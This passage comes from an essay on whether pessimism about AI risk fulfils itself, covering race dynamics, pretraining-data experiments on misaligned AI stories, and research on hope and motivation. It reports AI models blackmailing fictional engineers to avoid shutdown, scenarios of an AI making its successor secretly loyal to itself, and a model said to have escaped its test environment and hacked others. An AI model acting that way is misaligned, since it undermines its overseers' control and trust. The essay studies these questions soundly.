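Monitoring could help as well. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers defend their own proposal to stop making chips that can train the most advanced models, while still making chips that can only run approved ones. They argue that training models far more advanced than today's would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, which would be hard to hide. If they are right, racing alone would bring less advantage, because others would notice and respond. Each side could also check on the other instead of having to trust it.

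### Two kinds of pessimism

Häggström distinguishes pessimism about solving the technical alignment problem from pessimism about whether people can collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe them out. He thinks undue pessimism about collective restraint is much more lethal because it can be self-fulfilling. A company or country that expects others to keep building has less reason to hold back. People's ability to coordinate also consists largely of their trust that coordination can work.

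He concedes that pessimism about the technical problem could also be somewhat self-fulfilling, by demoralising researchers. But he expects them to keep working even if pessimism becomes widespread, because they would still want to know what determines an advanced intelligence's goals. He ranks that question with the origin of life and the mystery of consciousness.

This seems right about researchers who would work on the problem for its own sake. It is less convincing about funders, who may be less fascinated by it, and about students with other careers open to them. At least two students reportedly decided against working on AI after reading Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post. Still, losing some researchers would lower the chance of a solution gradually, as in the first formula, while a loss of trust between rivals could end all restraint at once.

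The two kinds of pessimism can also have opposite effects. Häggström notes that a poor outlook for the technical problem gives people more reason to work on collective restraint. It could also change the developers' payoffs. Suppose both developers think racing alone is worth 5 because they expect to control what they build. If they come to doubt this and value it at 3, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. So a speaker who wants an international agreement might do well to be gloomy about alignment and hopeful about governments, provided she believes both.

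Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, held roughly the reverse view. His 2024 report, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, recommended that the United States race as fast as possible towards AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Häggström admired the report's account of what was happening inside the leading companies but thought its policy advice was dangerous. He describes Aschenbrenner as optimistic about alignment and extremely pessimistic about restraint. Aschenbrenner ruled out the possibility that the Chinese Communist Party would hold back from a world-destroying project unless an obviously superior United States forced it to. Häggström thought Aschenbrenner hadn't explained his reasons well enough.

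Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view sets q close to zero and races. A Chinese official who reads that influential Americans think this way has good reason to lower her own estimate of American restraint. If she then recommends racing, Aschenbrenner will seem to have been right. Readers compiling *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggested his report and its effect on race dynamics as a possible case, with a question mark. That doubt is fair because companies and governments had plenty of reasons to race before he wrote anything. His pessimism may also have been correct. If China would have raced whatever Americans said, his prediction was an ordinary forecast rather than a self-fulfilling one, and the United States would have received the worst payoff in the table by holding back.

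Häggström, who credits Yudkowsky with distinguishing the two kinds of pessimism, says that Yudkowsky took it as a hopeful sign when AI risk suddenly became a respectable subject in early 2023. Yudkowsky became somewhat less pessimistic about collective restraint, as his *Time* article that March showed. He did not need to adopt a belief for its usefulness to do this. When success depends on what other people think, a favorable change in their views is evidence that success is more likely, and a strictly accurate forecaster should raise her estimate.

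Amodei has expressed both optimism and pessimism of the kinds Häggström describes. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and said humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. Near the end, he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop. He could envisage only a slight moderation, in which democracies denied those countries chips and used the resulting lead to build more carefully.

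By Häggström's reasoning, the claim that nobody can slow down much is more likely to be self-fulfilling than the one Amodei warned about. When the head of a leading AI company makes that claim, his rivals have less reason to expect him to slow down.

Ten months later, in a new essay, Amodei called for controls on how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, or longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security progress by January. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

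A leading participant's view of what is possible can shift within a year, and his rivals may respond. But Amodei hadn't answered his own earlier argument about authoritarian countries. He now wanted American legislation because he thought only a law could ensure that most companies complied, but an American law does not bind China. Anthropic also kept its smaller-scale research going during the delay. Ines could reasonably count all this as mildly good news for her treaty, but it would not justify raising her estimate from 10% to 60%.

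### Certainty as a pledge

People sometimes overstate their confidence to show one another that they won't quit. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay on "I believe that we will win" gave the example of friends starting a band. Each thinks the band is worth the effort if it has at least a 50% chance of success. Each privately puts the chance at 70% if everyone stays committed, and at almost nothing if anyone leaves. But moods and estimates fluctuate, so one of them will probably have a bad month, decide that the chance has fallen below 50%, and leave.

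Suppose there are four members, and each has a 20% chance of losing heart and leaving.

0.8⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 0.29

The band's real chance of success is 29%, so none of them should join, even though they all think it would probably succeed if they stuck together. If they all announce that they are certain to succeed, quitting would mean publicly admitting they were wrong, so each member's chance of leaving falls to 5%.

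0.95⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 0.57

The band is now worth starting. The announcements were false, and the friends may not have believed one another, but the announcements raised the odds because each friend had put some reputation at stake by speaking publicly. Their private estimates could have stayed at 70% throughout.

The same reader saw risks in this certainty. All four members might come to think the band is hopeless, and each might keep quiet because admitting it would feel like betrayal. People outside the band don't know that the certainty is a pledge, so they may invest in the band or get a false idea of how often bands succeed. The pledge builds some trust within each band, but if every band makes one, nobody can learn the real odds by listening to musicians.

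If every existential risk advocacy organisation says it is sure of its plan, donors can't tell which organisations have staff who no longer believe in the plan, and new researchers can't tell which problems still need work.

The friends could have made an honest pledge instead: "I think we have a 70% chance if we all stay, and I'll stay for two years even if I change my mind." Another reader suggested assurance contracts, in which people promise to do something if enough others promise it too. These leave everyone free to give their real estimates. The reader who gave the band example doubted that a bare promise to act against one's future incentives would convince people, and among friends he may be right. A deposit they forfeit if they leave might convince them better than any declaration of certainty. Governments can do something similar with inspections and penalties, so the negotiators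 of Ines's treaty need one another's optimism less than the friends do.

### Gloomy writing and AI training

Some people worry that pessimism about AI could fulfil itself more literally, through the text used to train models. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). The pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and essays warning that advanced AI will deceive its makers. If most descriptions of AI are like these, a model that is told it is an AI may behave as they describe.

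The AI researcher Alex Turner (2025) argued in the essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that when developers train a powerful model to predict a post saying that such models will probably have bad goals, the model becomes more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then get a company to try them on a large scale. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

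In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AI systems behaving well.

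The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles. The researchers wrote none for the textbook questions so they could test whether the effects would carry over. The figures below show how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

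| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples made by far the largest difference, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples made a small difference to the article questions and none to the others. Each question had only two options, so a model choosing at random would be wrong half the time. The 45% and 51% may therefore partly reflect models with no strong tendency either way.

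All the models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. Even the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But in other versions of the experiment that added the bad examples later in training, the harm persisted after post-training.

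The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and that they could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also note that their post-training was simpler than what leading companies do, and that its safety examples were mostly about people misusing AI, not AI systems deceiving people.

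The experiment is also weak evidence about advocates in particular. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't measure the harm done by people who warn about extinction. And 1% of the training text came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Ines would have to write nearly three million essays of 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens each, to match that.

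The AI Futures Project had already defended itself with a similar argument. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which misaligned AI may destroy humanity. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" and argues that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on fake documents saying that Claude, the company's AI, often cheats on its tasks. The model did cheat more, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also thinks that if writing about AI's dangers does turn out to have a serious effect on models, developers should clean up their data, because asking everyone in the world to stop discussing those dangers would not work.

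Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some reason to take pretraining more seriously. In tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers concluded that this behaviour came largely from the pretrained model and that post-training had not discouraged it enough. In one experiment, further training on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This doesn't show that warnings about AI caused the blackmail, because the pretraining text also contains many accounts of people threatening others to save themselves. Anthropic adds that its tests can't yet rule out a model choosing to do something catastrophic on its own.

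Turner doesn't think pessimists should keep quiet either. After a reader worried that people would use his essay to blame those who warn about AI, he added a note that developers should intervene in training and leave human conversation alone. He also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens of training data. Another reader pointed out that if training on unfiltered human writing is dangerous, people have to discuss the danger before anyone can filter it. Publishing the warnings would have been a mistake only if they were the sole source of the problem, and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which depicts a murderous AI, had already been out for decades.

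If the effect is real, it depends on what people write, not on what they privately believe. Ines could think humanity has a 1% chance and publish only stories about honest machines, or think it has a 90% chance and write a thriller about a treacherous one. Some of the cheerful stories that Tice and colleagues used came from a team called Hyperstition, which is also the name of the practice Yudkowsky rejects as lying to oneself. But nobody has to believe a story to write it, and a developer who wants a million more can generate them with a language model.

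## What hope and despair do to effort

James thought his climber would leap better if he trusted his legs, and Pettit thought people facing a 10% chance of success might lose heart and stop trying. Both assumed confidence affects effort. Psychologists have tested this on short tasks, and other researchers have tested whether hopeful or gloomy messages get the public to act on climate change and, more recently, on AI. Hardly anyone has studied people who work for years on something they expect to fail.

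### How much people expect of optimism

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, first asked when people think optimism is a good idea. They recruited 80 Americans online and described characters such as Jane, who has just invested in a new business. Participants learned each character's true chance of success, which ranged from 65% to 75%, and chose what the character should believe it was. When the character needed motivation to work hard, participants recommended overestimating the chance by 8 percentage points on average. When the character had important decisions to make, such as how to plan other finances, they recommended overestimating it by an average of only 2 points, which could easily have been random variation. Another 83 people, who answered the same questions using their own estimates of the true chance, recommended adding 13 points for motivation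 and 3 for decisions.

Armor, Massey and Sackett reported in 2008 that people recommend optimism over accuracy in many kinds of situations, especially when someone has committed to a plan and controls the outcome. Tenney and colleagues replicated the basic preference but showed that it mostly disappears when the person clearly has a decision to make.

Even the optimistic answers were modest. The first group said a character with a 70% chance should believe it was about 78%. Nobody asked them about someone like Ines, who would have to talk herself into raising her estimate from 10% to 60%.

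Psychologists call weighing up options "deliberation" and carrying out a choice "implementation". Tenney and colleagues cite earlier work by Taylor and Gollwitzer, and by Armor and Taylor, suggesting that people are more optimistic while implementing than while deliberating. If so, Ines's estimate may rise a little whenever she drafts inspection rules, even if she has learned nothing new. She would do better to write down her estimate while she is still deciding how to spend the year. But she can't keep the two phases neatly apart, because any news from the treaty talks may make her reconsider the backup plan.

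Tenney and colleagues also asked 305 people how much a character's outlook would change her chance of success. The best available information put it at 70%. If she could influence the outcome and believed her chance was 85%, they thought her real chance would rise by 3.4 points. If she believed it was 55%, they thought it would fall by 9.7. When she had little influence, as a silent investor in someone else's business, they thought confidence would add only half a point. (They still thought pessimism would cost her 6.5 points, perhaps because they took her gloom as a sign that something was wrong with the business.)

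By these estimates, each extra point of confidence adds less than a quarter of a point to the chance of success. So even the effect that ordinary people credit to optimism is much too small for the self-fulfilling cases, where each extra point of confidence must add more than a whole point. The participants also thought pessimism does nearly three times as much harm as optimism does good. If they were right, Ines has more to gain from avoiding despair than from being more confident than her evidence supports.

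### Trying longer without doing much better

Tenney and colleagues then tested whether people who feel more optimistic do better. In the first experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in five photographs as practice. A computer then told each of them, at random, to expect to get either 70% or 30% right on the real test. After this feedback, the encouraged group expected to get 66% right and the discouraged group 44%. But the encouraged group's scores were only about three points higher, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Observers who read about the set-up had predicted a gap of 14 points.

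The researchers got similar results with other tasks. The last column of the table shows the scores observers predicted for the encouraged and discouraged groups.

| Task | Test-takers | Encouraged | Discouraged | Observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 102 | 43% | 39% | 61% and 47% |
| Maths, online | 203 | 45% | 44% | 67% and 55% |
| Maths, in person | 109 | 54% | 54% | 76% and 47% |
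| Maths, online again | 301 | 38% | 45% | 65% and 50% |
| Finding a hidden figure | 310 | 5.6 of 12 | 5.3 of 12 | 8.1 and 6.1 of 12 |

In the fourth experiment, which also had a group that received no feedback, the discouraged group did best. That was probably luck, since its members seem to have been slightly better at maths from the start, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for practice scores.

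These results don't rule out an effect of optimism on performance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that encouragement could have raised scores in the first maths experiment by as much as eight points or lowered them by as much as five. Even an eight-point rise would be smaller than the 12-point gap the observers had predicted.

When Tenney and colleagues told 60 new observers exactly how confident the two groups felt, the observers still predicted a 14-point gap on the age test, so misjudging the groups' confidence doesn't fully explain their predictions. In a later experiment, 135 students saw seven facts about each person who had taken the maths test, including age and practice score, and still expected people from the encouraged group to get nearly one more question right out of ten.

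Tenney and colleagues suspect that people misread a real correlation. Confident athletes win more often, but partly because they are better athletes and know it. Stories about advocates have the same problem. An advocate's hope may have helped her campaign succeed, or she may have been hopeful because she could see that the campaign was going well.

The experiment with the hidden figure also measured persistence. Participants looked for Waldo, a children's book character, in 12 crowded pictures and could give up on any picture at any time. The researchers told half of them that they would probably beat 75% of people and the other half that they would probably finish in the bottom 25%. The encouraged group searched for 15 minutes on average, about a fifth longer than the discouraged group's 12.4 minutes. The difference in search time was statistically significant, but the difference in the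 number of Waldos found was not. If the measured difference in Waldos found is accurate, the extra minutes were only about a quarter as productive as the rest, perhaps because people who persist spend their extra time on the pictures they find hardest.

Tenney and colleagues describe an older experiment that had much the same result. In 1990 a researcher gave 64 students feedback that raised or lowered their confidence in their ability at a verbal task. The more confident students completed more problems but did not get more of them right. The experiment gives some independent support to the finding that confidence makes people persist, though both tasks were short.

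The Waldo experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether encouragement lengthened the search or discouragement shortened it. If encouragement lengthened it, Ines might work longer if she believed in a 60% chance. If discouragement shortened it, she may only need to avoid feeling beaten, and the people who keep hope apart from prediction say she can do that while believing the chance is 10%. The feedback was also about the participants' own skill, so it was more like the "Nothing is Beyond My Grasp" compartment that Soares once used than a forecast of whether humanity will survive.

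Persistence could matter much more in Ines's work than in a picture puzzle. Suppose extra confidence would keep her in the campaign for 12 years instead of ten. If each year raises the chance of success by one in a million, the two extra years would save 16,000 lives in expectation. But if the same confidence led her to choose a project that was a sixth less effective, she would achieve only as much in 12 years as she would have in ten on the better project.

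Encouragement doesn't affect everyone equally either. In the Waldo experiment, it affected persistence most among people who were optimists by temperament. The researchers hadn't set out to test this, so the finding may not hold up. If it does, the most pessimistic advocates may benefit least from encouragement. Tenney and colleagues also cite a 2001 study in which early failure motivated Japanese participants more than early success did, which was not true of North Americans.

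Expecting success is different from daydreaming about it. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has found that people who think they are likely to reach a goal tend to work harder for it, while people who often fantasize about reaching it tend to work less. She argues that fantasizing lets people enjoy their success in advance and hides the work still to be done. She recommends that people imagine success and then think about the obstacles to it.

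Part of the apparent benefit of positive expectations may come from the same misleading correlation, since people expect to succeed at things they are good at. But the warning about fantasies applies to some techniques for keeping hope separate from prediction. If Ines pictures the signing ceremony every morning, she may feel that some of the work is already done. Ladish says that imagining a good future gets him up in the morning, so the effect isn't the same for everyone. Ines could follow Oettingen's advice by picturing the ceremony and then the government most likely to refuse to sign.

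### Gloomy messages and climate action

Advocates also need other people to act, and climate researchers have argued for years about how to persuade them. *Can you picture it*, a 2025 paper on climate communication, describes the worry that frightening messages may make people feel helpless and the opposing worry that reassuring ones may make them complacent.

Vlasceanu, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage of literature. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could earn real trees for a planting project by doing a tedious task, which was to search pages of numbers for those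 with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page, up to a maximum of eight, earned one tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message. But the people who saw it went on to plant fewer trees than the comparison group. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change or were unsure about it.

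A message urging people to work together also seemed to reduce tree planting, as did writing a letter to a child about what one was doing for the climate. Neither sounds likely to cause despair, so the results for gloomy messages don't prove that gloom gets people talking and stops them working, though someone who favours hope could read them that way. The messages that reduced tree planting also took longest to complete, so some participants may have run out of patience. Impatience probably isn't the whole explanation, because some of the harmful effects remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time.

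In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the results for Americans. The scientists were no better than the public at predicting the effects on tree planting, and neither group was accurate, even when judged against simple rules such as assuming that no message would make any difference. An advocate who feels certain that gloom paralyses people, or that it rouses them, is probably relying on similar intuitions.

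Good news can weaken motivation too. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message left people feeling less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help than the pessimistic one did. The researchers had thought it might also make people feel that action works, but it didn't. In a separate survey of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly related to motivation, and hope only weakly. Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*, describes another study in which appeals with pessimistic endings seemed to engage people more than those with optimistic endings.

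These results count against hopeful messages that the danger is shrinking, but hopeful messages that people's efforts work have done better.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective message described campaigns that had worked, such as the Sunrise Movement's push for climate policies that Congress later passed. It also told people that taking part would make them happier and help them form deep connections. It raised public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 points on a 100-point scale. It raised political advocacy, such as signing petitions or writing to representatives, by 6 points. Follow-up analyses suggested that the message worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could achieve something together, although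 its emotional appeal also mattered.

Many of these outcomes were promises, which are easy to make, but participants could also write letters that the researchers delivered to politicians. About 41% of the comparison group wrote one. A message presenting climate action as patriotic raised that share the most, to roughly 47%. Only a quarter of the participants responded when the researchers contacted them again two weeks later, too few to show whether any of the effects lasted.

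Ines could use the most effective kind of message without raising her estimate of the treaty's chances. She can tell volunteers about treaties that worked, and about how much she likes her colleagues, while still thinking this treaty will probably fail. She would be telling them that effort makes a difference, which is true even if the chance of success is 10%.

People's willingness to act on climate change varies with their reasons for hope. In a December 2013 survey, 1,310 Americans rated how far they agreed with reasons for hope and doubt about global warming. None of them was sure that it was a myth. Those who thought humanity would rise to the occasion were somewhat more willing than others to support climate policies and take political action. Those who trusted nature, God or technology to solve the problem were less willing. Psychologists call the first attitude constructive hope and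 the second false hope.

Doubts divided in the same way. People with constructive doubts, who doubted that others would do enough, were slightly more willing to act, while people who thought nothing could be done were less willing. False hope and fatalism often went together, because both imply that what people do doesn't matter. Constructive hope was also more strongly linked to political action among people who had constructive doubts. Ines has both, since she thinks a treaty could work but that governments probably won't sign one.

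These are only correlations, and acting may produce hope as well as result from it. When interviewers asked people at a climate march what gave them hope, some said they had felt none until they arrived and saw the crowd. Others still had none and had come because they thought it was their duty.

Pessimistic appeals may also do harm that doesn't show up in counts of signatures or donations. *The Bots of Persuasion*, a 2026 study of chatbots that asked people to give to charity, reports that pessimistic chatbots drew larger donations than optimistic ones, although the overall differences between versions were not statistically significant. People also found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after using them. If people react to human campaigners in the same way, pessimism is probably a poor choice for a movement that needs the same people to come back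 next month, though it might suit a charity that needs only one donation.

Some of the work that advocates need is creative, and fear may be bad for it. Sustainability Online's *Hope, not fear, can inspire creative problem-solving around sustainability, study suggests* describes two studies with close to 500 people in total. In the second, participants watched either a cheerful video about ways to limit climate change or a pessimistic one that expressed doubts, and the cheerful video did more to help them think creatively about the problem. It also discussed possible solutions, so it may have given people ideas as well as a better mood. The result is still of some interest to alignment researchers, who need new ideas more than public support.

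### Messages about AI

Few researchers have run comparable tests on messages about AI catastrophe. The most direct comparison of hope and fear comes from a master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One concentrated on the risks, one was more hopeful, and one mixed the two.

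The frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk most, and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulating AI, but the hopeful one increased it most, apparently because it also persuaded readers that regulation would work. Both fear and hope made people more likely to say they would read about or discuss the subject. This fits the climate results quite well, since the hopeful article did not deny the danger. But the experiment used only one article for each tone, so readers may have been responding to some other difference between the articles.

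Reassurance about AI may reduce support for regulation, as good news about emissions reduced motivation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans saw positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. The experiment did not test messages about extinction, but reassuring people about that risk seems likely to have a similar effect.

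Other tests are more about which risks to discuss than how hopeful to sound. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), written by people from advocacy and campaign organisations, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Dangers to jobs and children may also just be easier to picture. The result doesn't show that hopelessness puts people off, since a parent frightened about her child's mental health isn't hopeful either.

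In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups to test messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in support of safety rules worked with all four groups. The story began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups can show which words annoy people, but not how many listeners would go on to do anything.

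Talks can change people's estimates of the risk, at least in the short term. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction and Kestin interviewed him on stage, raising counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

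This result is weaker evidence than it seems that bleak forecasts don't cause despair. The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, so someone could raise her estimate of the danger while becoming more hopeful about stopping it. Nobody asked the audience how hopeful they felt or checked whether they did anything afterwards. There was also no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

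Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles about safety, but the change was too small to be a clear effect. So a speech that alarms the public may have very little effect on the researchers in the audience, whose motivation depends on other things.

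### From a short task to a career

The Waldo test took about 15 minutes, and the climate surveys measured what people did within minutes of reading a message, but Ines has to keep going for years. She can't skip to an easier picture when she gets stuck, and she may never learn whether she helped. The characters in the experiments on recommended optimism had about a 70% chance of success. None of these studies involved someone who thinks her project has a 10% chance and that everyone may die if it fails.

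Climate messages also reach a different audience. Most of their readers were doing little about the problem beforehand, so complacency was a real danger, but Ines already works on hers full-time. News that the danger had shrunk might keep a bystander from acting, while it might give her the first good night's sleep in months. It could also make her work less, if fear is what keeps her working. Experiments on bystanders can't show which effect it would have on her.

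Conservationists are a closer comparison, since many of them spend their careers trying to save species that may die out anyway. Park, Williams and Zurba (2020) noted that conservation biologists had argued vigorously about the benefits of hope, but that researchers had done relatively little research on whether hope encourages people to persist in conservation work. Far more research existed on hope and the public's willingness to cut carbon emissions, which is much quicker to study than why people leave a profession.

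The remaining evidence is personal testimony, which is easy to find and points in both directions. The climate surveys may explain why Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post put two students off working on AI but moved another reader to start. The students may have concluded that nothing anyone did would help, the kind of fatalism that the surveys linked to inaction. The other reader lost only the comfort of leaving the problem to experts. But these are only three people, and readers the post didn't affect had little reason to write in.

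A better study would follow people from the time they enter the field. Organisations that run fellowships could ask each newcomer for her p(doom), how much she thinks her own work can help, and how hopeful she feels. They could then ask again every year, and try especially hard to reach those who had left. The questions would need to be separate because someone who quits with a p(doom) of 90% may have lost hope for humanity or may only have concluded that her own project is useless.

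Even this would not separate cause from effect, since people who are already burning out may become gloomier about everything. An experiment could randomly offer some newcomers training in a technique such as Salamon's, which separates targets from predictions. If 30% of newcomers normally leave within three years and the training cut that to 24%, researchers would need about 850 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several organisations would probably have to pool their newcomers for years to find that many.

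## Whose estimates are biased, and in which direction

A 60% estimate from Ines would be wishful thinking only if the evidence supported a much lower one, and informed people disagree widely about what it supports. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Optimists and pessimists each suspect the other side of believing what suits it.

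### Estimates of what, and by when?

Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. When Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning in September 2026, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He was referring to future systems and, according to GDN Online, called the risk from existing models low.

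Two months later, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in a post that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). This risk is much broader than extinction, because it includes cases in which people survive but a major war has started.

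In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September, estimated a chance of about 50% that AI takes over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That forecast is about AI's capability, which AI might not use to overthrow the government.

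Surveys differ in the same ways. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk reexamined the answers that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023. Their median estimate was 5%, but the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about two scenarios and reported their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

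| Who | When | Outcome | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 5% |
| Expert panel (median), slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel (median), rapid progress | May–June 2026 | The same | By 2100 | 10% |
| 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk work (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
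| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris | November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life | Within one year | Maybe 20% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over, if people build it as fast as possible | None given | About 50% |

The wording of the questions explains some of the range of estimates, but Hubinger and the panel also disagree. Even if progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel gives only a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives a more than 10% chance that it will kill everyone by 2036.

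The word "catastrophe" can also cover much milder events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. In that study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic.

Even the format of the answer affects people's estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Experts are probably less affected, but even a far weaker effect could change their estimates severalfold.

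### Reasons to guess low

Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns $5 million of its shares. She can carry on if she concludes that the danger is small, but if she concludes that the company is endangering everyone, she may feel she has to give up her job, her colleagues and perhaps the money. Real employees face this choice. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market listing, then weeks away, could value the company at $2 trillion.

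Some people resist the financial pressure to be less alarmed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Their choices show that acting on alarm can be expensive, but not how many of their colleagues have become less alarmed as a result.

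People who build powerful models have reasons besides money to underestimate the risk. The work is absorbing and prestigious, and it would hurt to conclude that their last five years of it had made the world more dangerous.

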